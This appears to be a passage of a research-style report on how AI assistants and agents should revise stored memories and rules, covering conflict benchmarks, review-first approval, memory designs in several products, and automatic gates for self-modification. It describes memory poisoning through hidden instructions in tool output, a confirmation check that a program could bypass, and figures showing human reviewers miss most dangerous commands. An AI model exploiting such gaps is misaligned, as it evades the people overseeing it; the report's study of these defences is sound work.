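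Each case contains eight to eleven relevant memories and six distractors on similar subjects. In the main test, the researchers gave the model all of these, so it could not fail for lack of evidence. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o. Because several answers could be reasonable, two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored each response from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the stored memories.

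Even the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. On average, the five models scored nearly 15 on the context cases, about 12 on the source cases and between 10 and 11 on the oscillation cases. Every model was weakest at asking for the missing information.

The gap between noticing and asking was widest for oscillation. The models scored more than 3.5 out of 4 for staying faithful to the history, but at most 0.7 for asking. In Ethan's case, a model might recount all three failed attempts and then recommend detailed daily records again. It should first ask what made him give up, because a fourth attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

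GPT-5.4 asked worse questions when given extra information. In a subset of 60 cases, adding the six distractors lowered its score for asking from 1.74 to 1.54, while its score for noticing the conflict fell only from 3.36 to 3.27. In another example, a student called Riley kept restarting the same piano routine and giving up. With the distractors, GPT-4o recommended pop arrangements and printed fingering guides that suited her tastes, but it still didn't ask why the routine had failed before.

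An assistant with its own memory system may not notice a conflict it could ask a person about. If the system stores the clinic's record but loses Elena's account, the record looks undisputed. When Yang and colleagues had four memory systems extract the same facts from long conversations, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-Mem and MemOS in fewer than half.

### Choosing among six actions

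Fixed rules do not solve these cases. Taking the most common preference in the context cases gave a tie 28% of the time. A check based on opposing words detected only 18% of the conflicts. Always asking the user avoids a hasty decision but gives them no help until they reply.

Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a two-step policy. The model first writes down what is uncertain and what information is missing, and chooses one of six actions. It then writes a reply that carries out that action. The researchers told it to choose the least cautious action the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. The table applies the six actions to the running example.

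| Action | What the assistant could do about the rejected reports |
|---|---|
| Commit | Write short reports from now on |
| Answer conditionally | Offer a short version for managers and a long one for auditors |
| Ask | Ask whether length was the reason for the rejections |
| Verify | Check the auditor's written requirements |
| Defer | Leave the rule alone until the user has finished reviewing the drafts |
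| Reversible trial | Write the next two reports short, keep the old rule on file, and compare the reactions |

A reversible trial reduces the harm from a mistake. If the assistant keeps a full version of each report that the auditor can request at any time, wrongly shortening the reports might cause a loss of 2 units instead of 20. With a 97% probability of a change, the expected loss from a trial is then 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, compared with about 0.15 for asking. The assistant can therefore try the short version without asking, as long as the user can see what it has changed.

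Claude Sonnet 5 matched its actions to the type of conflict most clearly, although the researchers did not tell it which type it faced. It chose a reversible trial in 68% of oscillation cases, a conditional answer in 52% of context cases and verification in 74% of source cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro simply committed to an answer in 37% of oscillation cases and 40% of source cases.

With the policy, all three tested models matched their confidence and advice to the evidence better than when they answered directly. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o also got better at asking for the missing information, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse, so its overall result barely changed. GPT-5.4 was the only judge for this comparison. Every TANGLE case contains an unresolved conflict, so the benchmark cannot show how often models using the policy would ask needless questions about ordinary requests. No one answered the models'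 questions, so the scores measure how well a question targets the uncertainty, not how much the answer would have helped.

### What makes a question useful

The scoring guide for TANGLE gives a practical definition of a good question. In the context cases, a question scores 1 if it is about an irrelevant subject, 2 if it is about a related detail that wouldn't settle the matter, and 3 if it is about the missing fact. To earn the full 4 points, the assistant must also explain how the answer would change its advice. In Greg's case, it would ask whether he is on duty tomorrow and say that he should avoid alcohol if he is.

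The question also has to go to someone who can answer it. Elena cannot tell whether the clinic's record belongs to her daughter, and the pharmacy's list of past ibuprofen purchases does not show that the medicine is safe. The assistant should suggest that she ask the paediatrician to check the record, and recommend no change to the medicine until then.

In the running example, a bad question would be: "Your saved preferences may be out of date. Should I update them?" The user can't tell which preference the assistant means or what it would change. A busy user might say yes just to move on, and the assistant still wouldn't know whether to write shorter reports or fix something else. If the vague wording raised the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 15%, the threshold would rise to 0.25, and the question would no longer be worth asking after the sixth draft.

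A better question would be, "You rejected four of my last six reports, all of them long. Should I write shorter ones from now on, shorten only the reports for this project, or keep the length and fix something else?" The user can see why the assistant is asking, and the three answers would replace the rule, narrow it, or keep it. The third option matters most if the reports were rejected for wrong figures, because a choice between only long and short would push the user towards changing a rule that was still right.

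## How does a review-first policy work, step by step?

Under a review-first policy, the system writes down a proposed change, and a person has to approve it before it takes effect. This is useful because a clarifying question works best when the person who can answer it is already in the conversation. Evidence against a rule may build up over weeks, and the person responsible for the rule may be someone else.

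Zhou and colleagues distinguish four stages in a rule change: the agent observes the evidence, proposes an update, adopts it and reuses it in later work. Under a review-first policy, a person reviews the proposed update before the agent adopts it, so an agent may notice a problem within seconds and still follow the old rule for days.

### One change from start to finish

Suppose that the four rejected drafts in the running example were status reports for managers, and that the two accepted ones were for an auditor. The change goes through eight steps:

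1. The assistant logs each conflict as it happens. The entry names the rule, the draft and the user's reaction, and links to the original conversation. A summary is not enough, because agents sometimes learn from failures that never took place. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which such failures led to lasting rules in 15 of 60 runs.
2. It groups cases that may share a cause. The four rejected drafts had the same kind of reader, and two of them also contained the same wrong sales figure. If a proposal about report length is already waiting, the assistant adds the new evidence to it instead of sending another.
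3. It drafts the smallest change that fits the evidence and states its scope. Here, that is a two-page limit on status reports for managers. The auditor's reports stay long.
4. It attaches the evidence on both sides, including the 45 long drafts that the user accepted earlier.
5. It submits the proposal to someone with authority over the rule. For a personal preference, this is the user. For a rule about database migrations, it may be the head of the database team.
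6. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the proposal. Before applying an approved change, the software checks that nobody has altered the rule since the assistant wrote the proposal. If the reviewer rejects it, the assistant keeps the proposal and the reason on file.
7. The assistant monitors the results, both for the managers' reports and for the auditor's, which should not have changed.
8. If the change does harm, the assistant rolls it back and tells the reviewer.

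The proposal should state the condition for a rollback in advance, so that nobody has to decide afterwards how many complaints are too many. Suppose the assistant restores the old rule if the user rejects at least three of the first six short reports. If the change was good and the user rejects only 10% of short reports, the assistant will undo it 1.6% of the time. If the change was a mistake and the user rejects 60%, the assistant will undo it 82% of the time.

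A rollback restores the text of the rule, but it can't undo the effect of a report that a manager has already read. Rolling back a change also gets harder once other changes depend on it. If the assistant has since saved a template for two-page reports, the restored rule will conflict with that template. The log should therefore show which later changes relied on the original one.

### The record a reviewer sees

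For the running example, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current rule | "This user wants long, detailed reports." Applies to all reports. The assistant inferred it from accepted drafts; the user never stated it. |
| Proposed rule | Status reports for managers: two pages at most. All other reports: no change. |
| Evidence for the change | The user rejected four of the last six long drafts. All four were for managers. On one, the user commented, "Too much for an update." |
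| Evidence against | The user accepted 45 of the first 50 long drafts, including 18 of 20 for managers. The assistant has not yet tried a short one. |
| Other explanations | Two of the rejected drafts contained a wrong sales figure. |
| Estimate | 84% that the user now rejects long drafts more often. This does not show that length is the reason. |
| If the change is wrong | Managers may miss a detail they need. |
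| Until you decide | Managers get a one-page summary with the full report attached. |
| Rollback | The old rule returns if you reject three of the first six short reports. |
| Your options | Approve; change the scope; keep the old rule; report a different problem. |
| Deadline | Seven days. Without an answer, the old rule stays. |

The user accepted 18 of 20 earlier long reports for managers, so the rule was probably not too broad from the start. More likely, the user's preference has changed for this one kind of report.

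The split between managers and the auditor could still be a coincidence. If the type of reader made no difference, there would be a 1 in 15 chance (about 7%) that the four rejections fell on exactly the four managers' reports. If the assistant had compared five such features, each dividing the drafts four to two, the chance that at least one matched the rejections perfectly would be about 29%, so the assistant should report how many features it compared. Counting only the managers' reports would raise the estimate from 84% to 96%, but the higher figure would be misleading because the assistant chose that group after seeing the results.

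A reviewer also needs to know which other rules the change would affect. For example, a two-page limit might contradict a note that every report must include the full data table. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Commit*, built an interface for finding such conflicts in lists of requirements or AI memories. When a user enters new information, the program highlights entries that may contradict it and explains why. Entries that need attention appear in red, and ambiguous cases appear in pink. The user can then edit or delete each entry or ask the model to rewrite it.

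Some conflicts are a matter of interpretation. In one of the researchers' examples, a game has two notes about a spaceship's warp drive. The first is that the drive can exceed the speed of light, and the second is that it starts slowly and then suddenly runs "at a very high speed". A new rule that no material can travel faster than light contradicts the first note, but whether it contradicts the second depends on what the designer meant.

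Twelve people tried both this interface and OpenAI's Canvas, in which users edit a document by chatting with a model. Half of them first used the new interface to find the conflicts, without any rewriting by the AI, and then resolved them one at a time, although a single command could have revised the whole list. Participants felt more in control than with Canvas and did not report a significantly higher workload, though such a small study could easily have missed a real increase. The fact that half of them looked for conflicts before revising supports showing the affected rules before suggesting new wording.

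### Making the approval binding

A model that can write directly to its own memory can ignore an instruction to ask first. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design for an assistant used in foreign trade. The design applies to the assistant's skills, which can include reference files and switch on existing plugins, so changing a skill's text may affect which tools the agent can use.

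The agent can read skills and propose changes to them, but it has no command to change them. The server stores each proposal and shows the user every file that the change would write. If the user confirms, the server applies its stored copy, so the agent cannot show one text and save another. The server refuses an update if the skill has changed since the proposal. It also lets old proposals expire and limits how many each user can have. In an earlier release, only the user interface enforced confirmation of new skills, so a program that bypassed the interface could have bypassed the check.

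EvoAgent keeps one previous version of each skill. This is enough to undo the latest change, but a mistake may be noticed only after a second change has replaced the saved version. A longer history avoids this problem and takes little storage, since the files are mostly text.

The rules are looser for other kinds of memory. When the user states a fact about their business, the agent can save it directly to the user's profile, but it must ask before correcting the profile based on a pattern across conversations. It can write to long-term memory without confirmation, so a wrong note there could still affect later sessions.

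Zhang and colleagues wrote 55 automated tests of the proposal system, and the released version passes all of them. The tests cover cases such as two changes at the same moment and a confirmation that fails halfway. They show that the software follows its procedure, but the researchers did not test whether the procedure leads to better skills.

### What to do while the proposal waits

The assistant has to keep working while it waits for the reviewer's answer. It can keep the old rule, follow the recent evidence for current tasks, or take a reversible action. The best choice depends on how likely a change is and how much harm each mistake would cause.

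After six drafts, the probability of a change in the running example is 84%, so keeping the old rule has an expected loss of 0.84 units per report. Following the recent evidence has an expected loss of only 0.16 if both mistakes are equally bad, but 3.2 if wrongly shortening a report does 20 times as much harm, as with the auditor's reports. The reversible trial described earlier, a short report with the full version attached, has an expected loss of 0.32. If five reports are due before the reviewer answers, the expected loss totals 4.2 units under the old rule and 1.6 under the reversible trial, so a slow review can lead to large losses even if it reaches the right decision.

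| Choice while waiting | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | The rule is a prohibition, or the evidence against it is weak | Go on asking for approval before every database migration |
| Follow the recent evidence | The evidence is strong, and a mistake would be minor and easy to notice | Use the shorter greeting that the user has typed in each of the last ten emails |
| Take a reversible action | The evidence is uncertain, or one mistake is much worse than the other | Save an email as a draft instead of sending it |

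Keeping the old rule can be risky. If the conflict is about a delivery address, another parcel sent to the old address may go to a stranger. The assistant should hold the parcel until someone confirms the address.

The policy needs to limit how long an assistant can follow recent evidence while its proposed rule change awaits review. An assistant that shortens every report for three months during that wait has changed the rule without approval. The policy could let it depart from the rule for the next five reports, as long as it tells the user each time. Zhou and colleagues consider a provisional update appropriate when its scope is narrow and its effects can be reversed. A short trial period keeps the scope narrow.

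The reviewer may also never answer. If the system treated silence as approval, it would still update rules automatically, only after a delay. It is safer to let the proposal expire and keep the old rule, much as CAPTURE lets an unconfirmed claim in quarantine fade. The assistant can submit the proposal again when it has new evidence. If many proposals expire, the assistant is probably sending too many or sending them to the wrong person.

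### When the disagreement continues after review

Suppose the user rejects the proposal after the seventh draft, says the length is fine, and then rejects the next two long reports as well. By the earlier calculation, the user's answer lowers the probability of a change to 62%, but the two further rejections raise it to 98%, so the assistant would be more certain than before it asked. It still should not resubmit the same proposal, because the user has said that length is not the problem. The next proposal should cover other possible causes, such as the wrong sales figure or late delivery.

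Narrowing the rule works when the rule is right for some cases and the recent results are right for others. A team leader may insist that all tests run on the test server because a faulty test once damaged live data, even though no logged test that only reads data has caused trouble. The team can then require the test server only for tests that write data.

An expiry date is more useful when people disagree about how long a situation will last. A manager may want to keep approving migrations until the team has restored a database from the new hourly backups, while the developers may expect to do this within a month. The manager can keep the rule for three months, then review it. The record has to state what happens on that date. A prediction can lapse, but a prohibition should stay in force until someone has reviewed it, so that one missed meeting doesn't remove it.

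If the parties disagree about how much risk to accept, more evidence may not settle the disagreement, which should then go to someone with more authority. That person needs to see both positions, the first decision, and the reasons for it. Seniority alone does not give someone the right authority. For example, a developer's line manager may have no right to relax a client's rule about the client's own data.

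### How four products handle changes to memory

Companies that sell AI agents use very different procedures. In all four products below, at least some memories take effect without a separate review.

| Product | Takes effect without a separate review | Needs a person's approval | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Notes that agents write as they work | A reorganised memory, if the developer chooses to review it | Return to an earlier version or to the original memory |
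| Gemini CLI | Instructions that the user gives directly | Memories and skills extracted from past sessions | Edit the memory file |
| GitHub Copilot | Facts and preferences, which the agent checks before use | None | Delete the entry or let it expire |
| VS Code | Notes on the user's own machine | Rules that the team moves into shared project files | Restore an earlier version of the shared file |

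In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, agents can both read and write a memory store by default. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that hidden instructions in a web page or a tool's output could plant content there, which later sessions would treat as trusted. Developers can make a store read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes. Every change creates a permanent version. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can see which agent and session a memory came from and return to an earlier version.

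A separate feature called dreaming, still a research preview, tidies up the memory between sessions. When it launched, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) described a choice for developers between automatic updates and reviewing changes before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream reads one memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganised copy without modifying the original. The developer can inspect the new store, correct individual entries, and either use it in future sessions or discard it.

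This makes a rollback easy, but the reviewer may have a lot to read, because a store can hold 2,000 entries. Dreams also replace contradicted entries with the latest value, and this newest-wins approach is vulnerable to planted claims. A reviewer should check the replaced entries against the transcripts, because a false update may not stand out in the new store. A developer who switches to the new store could also lose any notes that agents wrote to the original after the dream copied it.

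*Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a page of personal notes on the feature, summarises an Anthropic post from November 2026 with an example from the game Pokémon Red. Claude had noted a building on the wrong side of a mountain and kept falling off the same ledge. A dream checked the note against the transcript and corrected it. The run with the corrected note reached the next city, while a run with the wrong note and a run without memory never got past the mountain. This is a single example, and a game map is easier to check than a user's preferences. Anthropic also urged caution about moving notes into the text that every session loads, because a mistake there affects them all.

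Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the command line, comes closest to a full review-first policy. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that looks for lasting facts and repeated procedures in past sessions. It considers only sessions that have at least ten user messages and have been idle for at least three hours, and it makes proposals only when the evidence is strong. The proposals go to an inbox, where changes to existing files are shown line by line. None takes effect until the user approves it. The feature cannot edit active memory files, settings or the project's shared instructions.

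Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and subscribers to Google's consumer AI plans on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Companies with the relevant licences and users with paid API keys keep their access. Google directs everyone else to a new product, Antigravity CLI. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026), which announced the change in May, does not list Auto Memory among the main features that Antigravity CLI keeps.

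GitHub Copilot uses an automatic check in place of a reviewer. When it saves a fact about a software project, it also cites the lines of code that support the fact. Before using the fact, an agent checks those lines in the current version of the code. In an example from GitHub, the saved fact is that an interface's version number must match in three files, and Copilot cites a line in each. If the code contradicts the fact or a cited line doesn't exist, the agent is encouraged to save a corrected version.

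This works well for facts visible in the code, but the citations show only that the three numbers match now, not that they have to. Preferences are harder still. GitHub's documentation says that Copilot uses "its best judgment" to decide whether a stored preference still applies. Copilot deletes entries after 28 days without use, although successful use may restart the 28-day period. A preference that matters only at the end of each quarter would disappear between uses. Repository owners can view and delete stored facts, and users can do the same with their own preferences. The feature is in public preview.

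GitHub tested the check by planting false memories with irrelevant or invalid citations. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it doesn't give the number of cases. GitHub also ran a test with real developers, who accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes into the project when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory. These comparisons test the whole memory system, so they do not show how much the citation check contributed.

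VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets agents keep notes on the user's machine. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* recommends four steps when a note about a project proves stable and useful to the team:

1. Check it against the project's code and configuration.
2. Move it to a shared document or instruction file.
3. Review the change in the same way as any other change to the project.
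4. Update or remove the local note.

The last step prevents the local note from contradicting the shared rule when the team later changes that rule. It makes sense to require review before a note goes into the shared file, because a mistake there affects everyone's work instead of one person's. However, the procedure depends on someone noticing that a note is worth sharing, so an outdated private note can mislead one user's agent for months without review.

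### Widening authority one skill at a time

An assistant that has proposed 50 formatting changes, all of them good, may no longer need approval for the next one. Its record with formatting reveals little about whether it should choose who receives a report. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose granting authority separately for each skill, in four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the person does |
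|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch how people work, without producing anything | Guides it through conversation |
| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Checks every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work for actual use | Approves it before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone, under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

After the observation stage, a skill moves up only if three conditions hold and a person explicitly authorises the move. The share of outputs that people had to correct must be lower than three periods earlier and below a fixed limit. If the system has a validated measure of quality, enough outputs must also pass it. Suppose each period has 20 outputs, the limit is 10%, and people correct six outputs in the first period, then five, three and one. The rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, which meets the first two conditions. If the rate later rises too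 far, the system automatically removes the authority, and the agent has to earn it again.

The first condition, taken literally, would hold back an agent that never makes a mistake, because a correction rate of 0% cannot fall. A designer could fix this by waiving the condition when the rate is already very low. But a low rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring the reviewer's attention, for example by occasionally planting errors.

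They also distinguish three reasons why an agent's work may stop meeting the standard. If the expert's methods have changed, the agent should observe new examples. If the agent has got worse, the system should return to an earlier version and increase the number of reviews. If the evaluation criteria have changed, the organisation should rewrite them and score past work again. In the running example, the user might now prefer short reports, the assistant might have started to ramble, or the company might have introduced a two-page limit.

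The evidence for the proposal is thin. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per test, a language model scored the agent's answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.957 on familiar topics and 0.930 after a shift to new ones, and it returned to 0.957 when the system combined several draft answers. The pilot did not test whether the rules for promotion and demotion lead to safe decisions, and its results have no margins of error.

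### Changes authorised in advance

A reviewer can also approve a whole range of future changes, together with the test that each one must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. Under a law from December 2022, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA guidance from December 2024 on devices that use AI recommends three parts:

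1. a description of the planned changes, including whether the software will make them automatically
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria fixed in advance and releasing the update
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. If the new version found only 93%, the company would not release it. The plan could not cover detecting tumours, because that would be a new use of the software.

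The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

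Two other articles limit how such a system may learn and operate. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A screening program that learned only from the applicants it had recommended could reinforce its early mistakes, because it would have no data on how the others would have performed. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, but it does not require a person to approve every change the system learns.

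These requirements do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A conformity assessment checks a system against these requirements, so Article 43(4) has little practical effect until they apply.

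Most personal assistants fall outside both sets of rules, but their users could authorise changes in the same way. A user might let the assistant adjust the length of status reports, within a range of one to ten pages, whenever the user rejects three in a row, as long as it reports each adjustment and never changes who receives them. If the user rejects 10% of reports at random, three rejections in a row will occur on average about once every 1,100 reports, compared with about once every nine reports at a rejection rate of 60%.

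Such a plan covers only the changes the user foresaw. If the reports fail because of a wrong sales figure, the assistant could try every permitted length without solving the problem. So the plan should also state when it ends, for example after two adjustments that bring no improvement. The assistant should then send the user a full proposal with the evidence.

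## Should a person or an automatic test check the change?

A review-first policy protects a durable rule only if the reviewer notices bad proposals. Recent figures on how people supervise a coding assistant suggest that reviewers often miss them. The main alternative is an automatic gate, which tries a proposed rule on test cases and saves it only if the results meet fixed requirements. Most of the evidence on such gates comes from 2026 preprints that used benchmark tasks.

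### How well people review

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a figure of 97%.

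If 97 out of 100 commands are safe, even a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that review is careless. Measuring accuracy requires a test in which the organisers know which commands are dangerous. The technology blog Hyrax reports the results of one that Anthropic ran. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed the same.

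Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the results are about commands, which differ from changes to a durable rule. A full comparison must also count the safe commands that each method blocks. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, it would block 89 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be safe.

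Asking a person to review every command in addition to the classifier would add a lot of work and little protection. The classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands. If a person independently catches 13.6% of those, 9.5% of all dangerous commands still get through. Reviewers also catch a smaller share as a session goes on, which suggests that each extra request makes later reviews worse.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. This is plausible, though a plan also contains more to disagree with, and the rejection rate doesn't show whether users rejected the right plans. A proposed rule change, presented with its evidence and scope, is more like a plan than a single command, so reviewers may do better with it than the 13.6% suggests.

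### Trying to break a rule before saving it

In falsification-gated self-evolution, an agent treats each lesson from experience as a hypothesis and tries to refute it before saving it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, describe how this works. The agent writes down when the proposed rule applies, what it changes, what effect to expect and which program can check the result. The system then applies the rule temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three sets of cases:

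| Test cases | Number | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on which the rule should help | 8 | The average score rises by at least 3 percentage points |
| Challenges, which the system selects to make the rule fail | 16 | The rule fails in at most 5% |
| Earlier tasks that the agent already solves | 16 | The average loss is at most 1 percentage point |

The challenges include tasks at the edge of the rule's scope and decoys that look similar but need a different action. A rule fails a challenge if it lowers the score or doesn't have its expected effect. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows no failures.

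The system accepted a rule for booking flights. When a user asks for a round trip and gives both dates, the agent selects the round-trip option before searching, fills in both dates and checks that both flights are present before it books. This rule improved performance on the target tasks, failed none of the 16 challenges and lowered performance on earlier tasks by 0.6 points.

The system rejected a rule that the agent should follow urgent instructions or apparent verification codes in a tool's output without checking what the user had asked for. The rule helped on several target tasks, so a gate that measured only this gain would have accepted it. But it failed 5 of the 16 challenges, which included hidden malicious instructions, and lowered scores on earlier tasks by 4.9 points.

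If a rule helps but is too broad, the system can narrow it and test it once more, provided the narrower condition would exclude most of its failures. Under one proposed rule, the agent would edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule raised the target score by 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 challenges, because some of those requests were about cancelling an event or adding a second one. The system limited the rule to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the rule then passed every challenge.

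In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 proposed rules. The gate rejected another 101 that met the requirement for gain but failed 23% of their challenges on average. A gate that tested only for gain would have saved these too. The 104 saved rules failed 1.3% of their challenges on average, so this run must not have used the standard settings, under which each rule faces 16 challenges and can fail none.

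Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the gate one at a time and measured how many of the saved rules did harm on tasks outside the tests:

| Version of the gate | Saved rules that did harm |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.6% |
| Without narrowing rules that are too broad | 4.4% |
| Without monitoring after a rule is saved | 6.5% |
| Without earlier tasks | 8.1% |
| With a language model as judge instead of a checking program | 9.4% |
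| Without challenges | 10.6% |

The result for the language-model judge matters most for personal assistants, because no program can check whether a report suits its reader. An assistant that used a language model to judge this would lose much of the gate's protection.

Sixteen challenges are also a small sample. A rule that fails 10% of such challenges has a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing all of them. The agent may propose up to three rules after one task, and if it submits three different rules of this kind, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. For the system to be 95% confident that a rule fails less than 5% of challenges, the rule would have to pass 59 in a row.

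The researchers proved that a stricter gate, which uses confidence limits of this kind, controls the true failure rate. With only 16 challenges, that gate could never accept a rule at the usual 95% confidence. Their experiments used the simpler gate, so the proof doesn't apply to the reported results. The system deliberately picks difficult challenges, though, so a rule will probably fail less often in ordinary use.

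### When a repair breaks something else

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while an agent is working. The harness is a layer of software around an unmodified agent. When the agent's scores stall or drop, the harness records the problem. The agent then reads the record and proposes a written rule to fix it.

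The agent may write any rule, and the rule can influence its work during the trial. But the runtime, the software outside the model, determines whether the rule stays for later tasks. The agent cannot edit the scoring, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of past decisions.

To test a rule, the runtime replays up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions where the agent did something well. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one of the failures. No score in any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more. If replay is impossible, the runtime monitors the next three sessions instead and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rarer. This weaker check includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to other abilities.

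The researchers compared agents with and without the harness on four sets of tasks covering everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop. They used four models and ran each task four times, for 16 comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the runtime kept 1,244 (54%).

Replay rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the original problem but damaged a protected case, and the other 172 did not fix the problem. The 211 probably understates how often repairs do harm, because replay checks only two protected cases. If a rule damages 10% of the agent's earlier successes, two cases chosen at random will miss the damage 81% of the time. Only 420 of the saved rules passed a replay test, so about two-thirds were saved through the weaker check.

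Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In the largest of these, with 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The researchers did not test a version that saved every proposed rule immediately, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from having rules at all.

Rules that pass the gate individually can also do harm together. In one comparison, the agent with the harness started 0.017 ahead of the agent without it and ended 0.016 behind, while its collection grew from 13 active rules to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The harness also retests the whole collection on recorded failures, but the decline came from small losses on many other tasks. A limit on the number of active rules might help, though the researchers did not test one.

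Checks like these take time and depend on accurate scoring. Total spending on models rose to 1.72 times the original amount, and tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for its scores after each turn. During development, the language models that did the scoring penalised the agent for using the harness's own harmless tools, an error that appeared in 14% of a sample of their explanations. Clearer instructions reduced this to 0.17%, but only after the researchers had noticed the problem.

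### The Two-Gate rule

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, asked when such a test can guarantee that a change makes an agent better overall. Their Two-Gate rule depends on three quantities:

- *Z* is the share of tasks on which the current agent fails.
- *L* is the amount that those failed tasks add to the agent's average score after the change. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks and the change fixes half of them, *L* is 0.15.
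- *D* is the average size of the change in score, up or down, on tasks that the agent already did well.

In the worst case, every change on the successful tasks is a loss, so the overall gain is at least *L* − (1 − *Z*) × *D*. The rule accepts a change only if the estimate of *L* is at least a chosen minimum τ, the estimate of *D* is at most a chosen maximum δ, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − *Z* + ε_Z) × (δ + ε_D) > 0.

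Here *Z* is the estimated failure rate, and the three ε terms are the error margins of the estimates. The chance that the estimates miss by more than these margins is at most β, so the probability of adopting a change whose true gain is below Δ is also guaranteed to be at most β.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and the designer sets τ to 0.15 and δ to 0.10. With error margins of 0.02, Δ is 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.12, or about 0.044, so any change that passes should improve the average score by at least 4.4 percentage points. With margins of 0.05, Δ is about −0.013, and the rule rejects every change because the measurements are too imprecise.

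The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Every task has a score between 0 and 1.
- The mix of tasks that users bring does not depend on which version of the agent they have.
- The test tasks are a suitable sample of that mix, and there are enough of them to justify the error margins.

To extend the guarantee to what users want, we must also assume that the score never differs from the true value of a result by more than some amount ε. The true gain can then be smaller than the measured one by up to 2ε. For an assistant that learns from ratings, ε may be unknown. The GPT-4o update, which looked good in a comparison on real users, shows that the score can differ from the true value by enough to matter.

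The guarantee also covers only the average. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the auditor's reports make up 5% of the tasks the assistant does well. A change could then ruin all of those reports and still meet the limit on *D*. The designer can prevent this by testing important groups of tasks separately, which requires enough test cases for each group.

A good agent has little room to prove that it has improved. The assistant in the running example had a 90% success rate before the bad run. With δ at 0.10, the Two-Gate rule cannot approve any change once the success rate reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.10, or 91%, minus the measurement error. An error of one percentage point would therefore block every change, including harmless ones. Cai and colleagues also give a version that subtracts the losses it measures instead of the largest loss it allows, which can approve some changes above the limit. But smaller gains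 take more testing to confirm. In the worst case, the minimum number of test runs doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

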